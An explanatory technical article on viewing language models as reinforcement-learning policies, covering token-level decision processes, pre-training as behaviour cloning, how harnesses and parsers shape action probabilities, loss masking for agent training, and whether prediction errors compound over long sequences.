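# Transformer next-token prediction as a policy over actions

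## What does it mean to call a language model a policy?

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and outputs a probability for every item that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such networks. To produce a reply, a program draws one item according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this with the longer text until the reply is complete. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017 in which the prediction at each position can use every earlier position.

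In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions to collect reward, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. A language model is already a policy, without any change to the network, if the next piece of text counts as an action. Researchers rely on this when they train chatbots on human ratings or let a model operate a computer. They also use transformers to play games and move robots, with codes for button presses or motor commands in place of words. It is less obvious how much we learn about such a system by calling it a policy, and the answer depends on some definitions.

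### Tokens and their probabilities

The items are tokens. A token may be a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, a punctuation mark, or a code for something other than text. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. Meta's Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 about 152,000, according to a table in *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026); OpenAI's gpt-oss models have some 200,000. A larger vocabulary encodes the same text in fewer tokens, but the model has to store a row of numbers for each entry. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that this extra storage is negligible for models with more than 100 billion parameters.

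For each token in the vocabulary the network computes a real number, the logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_{w} e^{z_w/T}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that whoever runs the model can set. For a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so a lower temperature makes the most likely token even more likely. The exponential is never zero, so every token has some chance of being chosen unless the program around the model excludes it.

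The context window is the maximum number of tokens the network can take in at once. Text outside it has no effect on the prediction. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists a window of 1,024 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and 131,072 for Meta's Llama 3. *You don't need long context* (2026) includes experiments on the open-weight model GLM 5.2 with windows of up to a million tokens.

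Generation is autoregressive, meaning each new token depends on all the earlier ones in the window, including those the model produced. The vocabulary contains a special end-of-sequence token, and the reply ends when the program draws it.

### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning describes an agent and an environment that affect each other in turns. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the parts with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, say 65°F. The action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The transition rule determines how the state changes after each action. Here it is the physics of the room, which the thermostat influences but does not control. The policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the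 temperature. For example, it might turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. A policy can also be random, so that in some state it turns the heater on with probability 0.8 and off with probability 0.2.

One run from start to finish is an episode, and the record of its states (or of what the agent could observe of them), actions and rewards is a trajectory. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return, and the sum from the current step onward is the return-to-go. Many systems shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so that an agent gains by reaching its reward sooner, but work on language models usually leaves the discount out. A reinforcement learning algorithm is designed to increase the expected return, which is the average over all the trajectories that the policy and the environment could jointly produce. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's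 probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the transitions.

In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action. Often the agent cannot observe the whole state, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of an agent in a maze whose camera shows a door. Many places in the maze have a door, and the right move differs from one to the next, so the agent cannot choose well from a single image. The usual remedy is to let the policy depend on the history of observations and actions, or on a summary of it.

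The bandit, named after the slot machine, is at the other extreme because its state never changes. The agent just picks an arm and collects a reward. In a contextual bandit the state varies, but the agent's actions don't affect it. Murphy gives the example of a clinical trial, where a doctor looks at a patient's features, picks a treatment and observes the result, but the treatment doesn't affect which patient comes next.

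### The token-level decision process

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation as a token-level Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens generated so far. The action is the next token, so the set of actions is the vocabulary. The transition appends the chosen token to the text. An episode starts with a prompt and stops at the end-of-sequence token.

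The state has to be the whole text so far because the last token alone carries too little information. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) illustrates this with a sentence that has reached "brown" and is about to continue with "fox". A state consisting only of "brown" would not be Markov, since what ought to follow also depends on the words before "brown". Keeping the full prefix solves this problem but creates an enormous number of states. With a vocabulary of 200,000, a single prompt has 40 billion possible two-token continuations. That is too many to store a table of action probabilities for each, so the network computes the probabilities on demand.

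The transition from one state to the next is unusual when the policy is a language model. A thermostat's designer may not know how the room will respond to each action, but a language model's "environment" only appends a token to a string, which is deterministic and known in advance. The transition is also reversible, unlike changes to a room, because one can return to any intermediate state by feeding the partial text back in, as Murphy notes. All this holds while the model is only writing. Once its output goes to a search engine or a human reader, they supply part of the next state, and the effects of an action may be random, unknown or irreversible.

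Accounts differ on whether the text is the state or only an observation of it. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes generation as a partially observable process, with the token history as the observation. Both descriptions are legitimate, depending on what the environment includes. The model observes the full state if the environment is only the text, but the text is a partial observation if the environment also includes the person who typed the prompt and what they wanted.

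The reward usually comes only at the end of a response. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026), every token has a reward of 0 until the end-of-sequence token, when the whole response $y$ to the prompt $x$ receives a score $R(x, y)$. The score might come from a checker that compares a final answer with the correct one, or from a second network trained to predict human ratings. Han and Hu also assume that generation always stops, which a maximum response length guarantees in practice.

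The probability of a complete response follows from the chain rule of probability:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots\pi(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

$\pi$ is the usual symbol for a policy, and each factor is a probability given by the softmax. This product is the trajectory probability from the previous section without the environment's factors, which all equal 1.

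Suppose a weak model receives the prompt "The capital of India is" and every reply stops after two tokens. The model gives "New" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and, after "New", gives "Delhi" a probability of 0.7. The probability of "New Delhi" is then 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If that answer gets a reward of 1 and every other answer gets 0, the expected reward at the prompt is 0.42 × 1 + 0.58 × 0 = 0.42. It rises to 0.7 after "New" and falls to 0 after any other first token, although the model has not yet received a reward in either case.

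Strictly speaking, the policy is the network together with the decoding rule, including the temperature. If the program always takes the most probable token instead of drawing at random, the same network outputs "New Delhi" every time and the expected reward is 1.

We can also treat "New Delhi" as a single action with probability 0.42. The episode then has one step, and the problem becomes a contextual bandit. Lambert describes the usual training on human preferences this way, since each prompt comes from a dataset and the model's completion doesn't influence the next prompt. The expected reward is the same whether each token or the whole completion counts as an action, but the choice matters for training and for longer interactions.

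### Pre-training as imitation

A language model learns probabilities like the 0.6 and 0.7 above during pre-training, the first and largest stage of building it. Developers adjust the network to give high probability to each token that actually came next in a huge collection of existing text. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used a procedure of the same form, called behaviour cloning. They record a demonstrator, such as a human driver, and train a policy by supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation.

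The match is exact. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss as the search for the policy that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log\frac{1}{\pi(a_h^i \mid x_h^i)}$$

where $x_h^i$ is the situation at step $h$ of the $i$-th recorded trajectory, $a_h^i$ is what the demonstrator did there, and $H$ is the number of steps. Read "document" for trajectory, "the text so far" for the situation and "the next token" for the action, and this is the pre-training objective of a language model. Foster and colleagues themselves remark that the scheme forms the basis of autoregressive language modelling. Engineers on the language side know the same quantity as cross-entropy. If a document in the collection answers the India prompt with "New Delhi", the weak model's loss on those two tokens is −ln 0.6 − ln 0.7 ≈ 0.87,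 which is also −ln 0.42. Minimising the sum over all documents therefore means choosing the network under which the recorded text as a whole was most probable, the method that statisticians call maximum likelihood.

The logarithmic loss rewards a policy for matching the proportions in which demonstrators choose each action. The simplest form of behaviour cloning instead counts how often the policy's choice differs from the demonstrator's, so a policy can do well by always making the most common choice. If, say, 60% of the documents containing the India prompt continue with "New", the average logarithmic loss at that point is lowest when the model gives "New" a probability of exactly 0.6. More generally, *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) explains that if the class of policies contains the demonstrator's and the optimisation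 is perfect, the result is the demonstrator's own distribution over actions. This guarantee covers only histories that occur in the data.

Many people wrote a language model's training text, so the demonstrator is an imagined composite author. Pre-training approximates this author's policy, which is to choose each continuation about as often as writers did in similar contexts.

Training of this kind uses teacher forcing. At every position the network receives the recorded prefix, even if it would have chosen differently earlier, and has to predict the recorded next token. If the document reads "New Delhi", the model practises predicting "Delhi" after "New", even if it might have produced "Mumbai" instead of "New". Teacher forcing is efficient because, as Han and Hu observe, a transformer can score all the tokens of a given text in one pass but has to generate them one by one. In reinforcement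 learning terms, the training data are off-policy because they come from somebody else's choices. On-policy data would be trajectories that the model generated.

Pre-training itself can also be written as reinforcement learning. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats each token as a one-step episode and derives the reward that would produce the same updates as cross-entropy. This reward is 0 for every wrong token and $1/\pi$ for the recorded one, where $\pi$ is the model's current probability for it. A recorded token with probability 0.01 therefore gets a reward of 100, while one with probability 0.6 gets about 1.67. This is an odd reward, because the model draws the recorded token with probability $\pi$ and then receives $1/\pi$, so its expected reward is 1 however good or bad its predictions are. The derivation works because the training procedure treats the reward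 as a fixed number while computing each update. It shows that the two kinds of training share a mathematical form, but not that a pre-trained model has been collecting reward in the ordinary sense.

### Three claims under one word

People who call a language model a policy may mean that it defines one, that it was trained to act well, or that it pursues goals. Each claim needs different evidence.

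A language model defines a policy by definition. A policy is a probability distribution over actions given a state or history, and a language model outputs a probability distribution over tokens given a text. Any other conditional distribution over next items also qualifies, such as one given by a table of how often each letter follows another in English, or by a transformer with random weights. Lambert's thermostat has a policy even before it has learned anything, when it switches the heater on and off regardless of the temperature. Calling a particular model a policy is therefore not a discovery about that model.

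Pre-training alone does not show that a model was trained to act well, because a clone is only as good as what it copies. Foster and colleagues stress that their "expert" is an arbitrary policy which need not be optimal. In the India example, if 0.6 and 0.7 are the true proportions in the training text, the weak model imitates that text perfectly and its cross-entropy cannot be improved, yet it still gives the wrong answer 58% of the time.

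Lambert illustrates the difference with two 405-billion-parameter models. He gives Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only pre-training, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, moves on to the governor of Florida, and then produces fragments of web pages, including a note that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training on instructions, preferences and checkable tasks, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models define policies over the same kind of action. The base model's continuation still fits its training objective, since web pages do ramble like that.

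The claim that a model pursues goals is stronger still, and a result by Rafailov and colleagues shows why it doesn't follow from calling the model a policy. They study a form of reinforcement learning that adds a bonus for keeping the policy random. In that setting, the best policy is always a softmax over the expected future reward of each action. A language model's output is a softmax over its logits, so one can treat the logits as expected future rewards and calculate backwards to the token-by-token reward function that would make them correct. Such a function exists for any language model, and the model is optimal for it, though the function may not be smooth or well behaved. This is as true of the babbling transformer with random weights as it is of Tülu, so "it acts as if it were maximising some reward" describes every language model. A case for real goals has to rest on something more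 specific, such as how the model's behaviour changes when its circumstances do.

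## What must hold for token probabilities to serve as action probabilities?

A language model's output affects only its own text until another program reads it. Suppose, for example, that the player in a text adventure is standing in front of a closed door, and the game accepts three moves: wait, open the door, or take a brass key from a hook. A program called the harness builds the prompt, reads the model's output and carries out the move in the game.

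Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025), in *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, define the policy of such an agent by four components: the model, its generation settings (such as the temperature), a template that turns each observation into a prompt, and a parser that extracts a move from the reply or returns "invalid". Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, write the resulting action probability as a sum:

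$$\Pi(a \mid s) = \sum_{y:\; d(y,s)=a} \pi(y \mid c(s))$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $c(s)$ is the prompt that the harness builds from it, and $y$ is a complete output, whose probability $\pi$ is the product of its token probabilities. The harness decodes $y$ into an action $d(y,s)$, and the probability of an action is the sum of $\pi$ over all outputs that decode to it. For this sum to describe what the agent will do, the decoder must recognise the valid actions, and the settings and harness must stay fixed. For it to describe a good policy, the prompt must also contain the information the decision depends on, and the training procedure must distinguish tokens the model generated from tokens that came from elsewhere.

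### From strings to actions

Suppose each word is one token and the model stops after a complete command. Its probabilities in front of the door are as follows.

| Output | Product over tokens | Geometric mean per token |
|---|---|---|
| wait | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| open door | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| open the door | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| take the brass key | 0.28 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.204 | 0.67 |

The remaining 0.146 belongs to strings that the game cannot execute, such as "take the silver key".

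The most likely string is "wait", but the most likely action is opening the door, because "open door" and "open the door" are the same move in the game and their combined probability is 0.18 + 0.17 = 0.35. *CausalPlan* (2025) describes this merging step in a cooking task, where a model may write the action put_onion_in_pot with stray brackets, full stops or capitals. A clean-up program maps the variants to one action and adds their probabilities.

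Dividing each valid action's probability by the valid total of 0.854 gives 0.41 for the door, 0.35 for waiting and 0.24 for the key. These are the agent's action probabilities if the harness discards invalid replies and asks again until it gets a valid one. With a different recovery rule, the same model has a different policy. In the two grid games that Dilkes and colleagues used, the agent did nothing that turn if the reply was invalid. If our adventure worked like that, the 0.146 probability of an invalid reply would be added to waiting, raising it to 0.446 and making it more likely than the door.

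The last column of the table shows length normalisation, a common adjustment. Each extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1, so long commands tend to score lower than short ones. Dividing the logarithm of the product by the number of tokens, which gives the log of the geometric mean, removes that penalty. This ranks "take the brass key" first, because "the", "brass" and "key" are all nearly certain once the model has written "take". But an agent that samples its commands still takes the key only 20% of the time, so length normalisation defines a new policy rather than measuring the old one more accurately.

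The program also applies temperature to one token at a time, which gives different action probabilities from applying it to whole actions. Suppose that only the two door commands begin with "open", that one other word holds the leftover 0.07 at the first position, and that each 0.9 in the key command has a single alternative at 0.1. At temperature 0.5, the valid moves have shares of 0.43 (door), 0.31 (wait) and 0.26 (key). Applying the same temperature directly to the three moves would give 0.48, 0.35 and 0.16. With token-by-token temperature, the key is more likely at 0.5 than at 1, because the lower temperature raises each 0.9 in its command to about 0.99.

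At temperature zero, the program takes the most likely token each time. It picks "open" (0.35) and then "door", and opening the door happens to be the most likely action. If the model's second phrasing had been "push the door", the most likely first token would have been "wait", and the agent would have waited every time.

### Free text, fixed lists and separate outputs

Most current agents write free text, and a parser looks for the command in it. The designer doesn't need to list the actions in advance, and the model can reason before giving a command. But an action's probability is then the sum of the probabilities of every possible reply that ends in that command, and there are too many to enumerate. Mu and colleagues estimate such probabilities by sampling many replies at the same point and counting how often each action appears. With 100 samples, the estimate for an action of probability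 0.35 has a standard error of about five percentage points.

The parser can also fail on free text. One that searches for the first known command would read "I could open the door, but I will wait" as a command to open the door. Even a well-formed command may be impossible to carry out. *True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that keeps trying to add cucumber and pepper to a salad in a simulated kitchen that has neither.

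Some earlier systems avoided these problems by having the model score a fixed list of actions. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan et al., 2022) describes SayCan, a system built for a mobile robot in an office kitchen. SayCan had 551 skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". Google's language model PaLM gave the probability of each description as the next step of the plan, and a separately trained network estimated the chance that the robot could complete the skill from where it stood. SayCan multiplied the two numbers, executed the skill with the highest product, added its description to the text and repeated the process until "done" scored highest.

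Over 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan planned correctly 84% of the time and completed 74% of the tasks. Without the estimates of success, the rate of correct plans fell to 67%. It was 74% when PaLM wrote freely and each step was then mapped to the most similar skill. The differences were largest on the 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and its surroundings, where SayCan scored 64%, compared with 18% without the estimates and 36% with free writing. Choosing from a fixed list therefore guarantees that a command exists, but not that it makes sense in the robot's current situation.

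TWOSOME, a system by Tan and colleagues, multiplied the token probabilities of each valid command, then divided each product by the sum of the products for all valid commands. It trained the model by reinforcement learning on the resulting probability distribution. Multiplying token probabilities penalized longer commands such as "pick up the tomato", which was the right move but has more tokens than "serve the dish".

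Dividing a command's log-probability by its number of tokens overcorrected for length. The tokenizer split "chop" into "ch" and "op", and "op" followed "ch" with a probability of 90–99%. If "ch" has probability 0.2 and "op" 0.95, the word has probability 0.19 but a per-token score of 0.44, so splitting the word more than doubles its score. Tan and colleagues therefore divided by the number of words instead. That version learned the best policy in all four of their tasks, while the unnormalised version improved quickly at first and then collapsed in three of them. These were small tests, with a 7-billion-parameter model and three random seeds. The method's main drawback is that the model has to process every valid command before each move.

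A list with one phrase per action is also unreliable because synonyms outside the list take probability from the phrases on it. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC". If our adventure's list contains only "wait", "open the door" and "take the brass key", the renormalised probabilities are 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30, so opening the door, the likeliest action, comes last. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), synonyms cannot change which action ranks first if the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two entries. The adventure does not meet this condition, because the probability outside the list is 0.33 and the gap before renormalisation is 0.10.

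A more radical option is to give the model a separate output for actions. In *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (2022), Li, Puig and colleagues averaged the language model GPT-2's internal representations of the goal, the history and the current observation, and fed the average to a new layer that predicts an action. In VirtualHome, a simulated household, an action is a verb plus an object. BabyAI, a simple grid world, has seven actions. Synonyms and length no longer matter, because the model never spells out a command. The action must still be valid. An agent in VirtualHome has to grab an object before it can put it anywhere, so the available actions change at every step, and the program picks the most probable valid one.

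Li and colleagues trained this pre-trained network further on demonstrations. On VirtualHome tasks with new combinations of goals, it succeeded 58.2% of the time, compared with 47.0% for the same network trained from random weights. On familiar kinds of task, the network trained from random weights did slightly better, at 90.8% compared with 87.6%. In the BabyAI task of putting one object next to another, the pre-trained network succeeded 93.0% of the time with 500 demonstrations, compared with 16.8% for an earlier method. With 10,000 demonstrations, both succeeded more than 97% of the time.

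However, these results don't show that GPT-2's token probabilities were good action probabilities. The new layer had to learn the action probabilities from demonstrations, and freezing GPT-2's weights cut success on the new combinations to 17.0%. The language itself hardly mattered. When Li and colleagues replaced every word in the input with another random word, the network still reached 58.8% success after 20,000 demonstrations. Pre-training gave the network a good starting point for processing sequences.

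*Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) describes a model that keeps its vocabulary and gains extra entries for each environment's actions. The softmax covers only the entries available in the active environment, so unavailable actions have a probability of exactly zero and don't have to be discarded afterwards.

### What the prompt leaves out

A policy can respond only to what is in its prompt. Suppose a note early in the adventure warned that the door is wired to an alarm. If the harness later drops the note to save space, the prompt is the same as in a game without an alarm, so the model must give the same probabilities in both, however it is trained. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) makes this loss explicit by defining an agent's policy as acting on the output of a function that truncates or summarises the history.

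Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, measured how much the choice of what to keep in the context window can affect results. The same model attempted 169 software repair tasks in a tight window of 20,480 tokens. It solved 43 when given the conversation in time order, and 72 under a second configuration that shortened old tool results as the window filled. The second configuration also stepped in when the work stalled or repeated itself, so better use of the window may not account for the whole gain.

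The prompt can also vary in ways that should make no difference. In a partially observable problem, an optimal policy needs only the probabilities of the hidden states given the evidence so far. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, point out that two histories can support the same probabilities but differ in order, formatting or wording. The language model then receives different prompts and will generally choose differently. Their remedy is a separate program that calculates the probabilities and shows the language model only those. The program needs a model of the environment, which is rarely available for an office or a software project.

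### Whose tokens are they?

An agent's transcript contains the environment's replies as well as the model's reasoning and commands. While the agent is running, the harness has to stop the model at the end of each command, or the model may write the environment's reply itself. In training, the update must not treat the environment's tokens as the model's choices. Reinforcement learning makes the tokens of a successful trajectory more likely. If a winning game included the reply "The door is locked", an update with this mistake would make the model more likely to produce that sentence.

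The usual safeguard is a loss mask, a list with a 1 for each token the model wrote and a 0 for each token it received. *ReToolSQL* (2026) applies one to an agent that queries databases. The returned rows stay in the context, where the model can use them for its next query, but they don't affect the update. Without the mask, the model would learn to reproduce the contents of the training databases. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns that the mask is easy to get wrong in code. It recommends building the mask piece by piece along with the transcript and halting the program if their lengths differ or the mask is all zeros.

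The damage from a missing mask seems to depend on the system. In *Tool-Star* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model trained with several tools collapsed to a reward of −1 when the researchers removed the mask. They note that earlier work with a single tool had found otherwise, and suspect that feedback from several tools makes training less stable. Even with a correct mask, state transitions are less regular than in pure text generation. Within a reply, each state is one token longer than the last, but between replies a whole block of text that the model did not generate is added. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this irregularity makes it harder to estimate how well the agent is doing at each token.

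Masking is older than tool-using chatbots. Gato, which Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, built at DeepMind, was a single transformer with 1.2 billion parameters that played video games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. To train one network on all of this, they turned every kind of data into one long sequence:

- Text became tokens numbered 0 to 31,999.
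- Images became patches of 16 × 16 pixels, in reading order.
- Button presses and other discrete values became whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- Joint torques and other continuous values went into 1,024 bins, numbered 32,000 to 33,023.

The time steps were arranged in order, and each consisted of the observation, a separator and the action. Some token numbers are used for both text and buttons, so the harness has to use the context to decode token 12 as either part of a word or a button press.

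Gato's training loss covered only text and the recorded actions. Images and joint positions were inputs that the network did not have to predict. To act, Gato received a demonstration as a prompt, followed by the first observation. It sampled as many tokens as the environment's action format required, and the harness decoded them, carried out the action and appended the next observation. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 100, Gato scored above 50 on over 450 of 604 simulated tasks. Most of the experts were reinforcement learning agents, and Reed and colleagues trained Gato on episodes with at least 80% of the expert's return.

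A model can still benefit from learning to predict its observations. *RoboCat* (2023), a successor to Gato for robot arms, also learned to predict image tokens five time steps ahead, and this improved its performance. Supervised prediction teaches the network what tends to happen next, which is useful for acting. A reward-weighted update on the same tokens would instead assign credit or blame for the image as if the model had chosen it. The mask affects only the loss, so the model's own past actions remain in its context, and what it may infer from them is a separate problem.

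### The harness as part of the policy

The weights alone do not determine the policy, because action probabilities also depend on the prompt and the decoder. Specifying the generation settings as well doesn't always determine it either. Chattopadhayay and Halder note that commercial models can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero.

Mu and colleagues tested the effect of the prompt in a setting where they could calculate the best policy exactly. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on small web tasks, such as clicking the right element on a page, with one token for each available action. The prompt presented the instruction, the page and the list of actions as named fields. They then reversed only the order of the fields, which left the best action in every situation unchanged. The model's most probable action changed in 52% of situations, and its success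 rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. Showing the actions as a list barely changed the success rate (86.0%), while reassigning the action codes lowered it to between 57% and 68%.

Larger models in everyday harnesses look much less fragile. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models on software repair tasks in three widely used harnesses. Unlike most earlier studies, they also repeated runs without any change for comparison. No harness was consistently best. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed a median of 13% of outcomes, the same as rerunning the agent unchanged. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes 0.3% of the variation in success to the harness, 2.7% to the model and 32% to the task.

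Action probabilities can differ even when success rates are similar, because an agent can reach the same repair by different steps. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. Success rates also differ for some pairings of model and harness. Liu and Han found that the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses with one model, but 14 points above one of them with another model.

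The most likely explanation for the gap between these studies is how narrowly a model was trained. Liu and Han cite work in which models fine-tuned on transcripts from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while base models varied far less. Mu and colleagues found the same specialisation in their web agents. They compared six models, each trained in a different harness, and in every harness the model trained there came closest to the best policy. Further training can reverse the damage. Their trained model at first did worse in a new harness that allowed two clicks in one step, but after further training there it outperformed a copy given the same amount of training in the old harness.

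## Do small prediction errors build up over a long sequence?

A recording of an hour of careful motorway driving contains almost no data on how to get back from the hard shoulder. A policy cloned from that recording is trained only on positions where the driver put the car, but when the policy steers, its own actions determine the next position. If the car drifts slightly to the right, the policy's input is a view of the road that the recording barely covers, so its next action is likely to be worse. The same mismatch occurs in language models, because in pre-training they continue text that people wrote, but in use they continue text that they generated themselves. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and they call the growth of errors that may follow from it compounding error or error amplification.

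### A 1% error rate over 100 steps

Ross and Bagnell (2010) bounded how much small prediction errors can build up. Suppose that in the demonstrator's own situations the clone chooses a different action with probability $\epsilon$, that the task has $H$ steps (its horizon), and that the loss at each step is at most 1. Over the whole task, the clone's total loss can then exceed the demonstrator's by up to $H^2\epsilon$. One factor of $H$ counts the steps at which the clone can go wrong, and the other counts the steps that a single error can spoil. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the extra loss does grow with the square of the horizon.

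Take an error rate of 1% and a task of 100 steps. If the agent can never repair an error, its chance of finishing without one is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, and the expected number of steps lost is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^t\right) \approx 37.$$

In a 100-step task with a 1% chance of error at each step, an agent loses one step on average if each error affects only the step on which it happens. The quadratic bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100 steps, which is the whole task, so it gives no useful guarantee here. Growth with the square of the task length is easier to see when errors are rarer. At 0.01% per step, an agent that cannot repair errors loses about half a step in a 100-step task and about two steps in a 200-step task.

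Many problems lie between these extremes. Ross and colleagues cite a formula by Kääriäinen for a sequence of bits, each computed from the one before. A wrong bit makes all later bits wrong until a second error flips them back. With a 1% chance of error at each step, about 29 of 100 bits are wrong on average.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument about language models in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He reasoned that every token has some probability of taking the answer out of the set of reasonable answers. If these errors are independent, the probability that the answer is still reasonable falls exponentially with its length. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption", but he kept the conclusion. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he repeated it in September 2025.

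Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct output halves about every 70 tokens if the error rate is 1% per token, and about every 700 if it is 0.1%. At 0.1%, a 10,000-token answer would be free of errors about once in 22,000 attempts. Models now routinely write useful answers of that length, so either their error rate is far lower or the calculation does not apply to them.

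Miranda lists three assumptions that the formula needs: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is recoverable. The third matters most. If an agent that has gone wrong has a 20% chance of getting back on course at each step, then with the same 1% error rate it is off course for an average of between four and five steps out of 100, and it has a 95% chance of being on course at the end. The probability of a run with no errors is still 0.37, but many tasks don't require one. For example, a program that passes its tests is no worse because the agent introduced a bug and then fixed it. Miranda adds that an automatic checker, such as the proof checker Lean, makes recovery easier because the system can go back to the last valid step and try again.

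### Errors that lead to more errors

Independence also fails in practice, though this doesn't always help the model. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt listed five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of a perfect record after 15 turns. If a model's accuracy stayed at 99% on every turn, that chance would not fall below 50% until turn 69.

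Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn relative to the model's previous total, whether or not that total was right, so errors carried over in the total cannot explain the decline. They then rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. With no errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the context. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. Their explanation is that a model trained to predict likely continuations is more likely to make mistakes after a history full of them. Larger models were no less susceptible.

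Other measurements also contradict a constant error rate. *LongProc* (2025), a test of long structured outputs, found that errors per entry generally rose with length, although a constant rate did fit Gemini 1.5 Pro on two tasks. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a different mechanism for repetitive tasks such as arithmetic. In their model, small inaccuracies in the attention mechanism, which combines information from earlier positions, add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula has two parameters, roughly a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens, and it matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on most of their tasks.

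LeCun's formula can be too optimistic for models that answer immediately. But Sinha and colleagues found that past mistakes in the history did not affect recent models that reason in writing before they answer. These models could also carry out far more steps within one turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it answered directly, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. All of these models wrote one token at a time, so autoregressive generation alone cannot explain the weaker models' limits.

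### When the model can represent the demonstrator

So far the error rate has been a given, but it depends on training. Foster and colleagues asked how good a clone becomes after $n$ demonstrations. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the network could represent, taken as finite for simplicity, and suppose that the demonstrator's policy $\pi^\star$ is one of them. Then training with the logarithmic loss produces a policy $\hat\pi$ that satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

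$$D_H^2\left(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^\star}\right) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The left side is the squared Hellinger distance between the clone's and the demonstrator's probability distributions over complete trajectories. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. The number of steps does not appear on the right side.

With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta$ = 1%, the bound is 0.0037. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, this bound implies that at most 1.5% of the clone's runs contain any action the demonstrator would not have taken. This holds whether the runs last 50 steps or 5,000.

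Foster and colleagues' proof avoids the square by counting trajectories with at least one disagreement between the clone and the demonstrator. Both policies are in the same situations until they first disagree, so the share of such trajectories is the same whichever policy is in control, and later errors cannot raise it. Ross and Bagnell instead start from the share of wrong steps in the demonstrator's situations, so they must also allow for whatever happens after the clone has left those situations.

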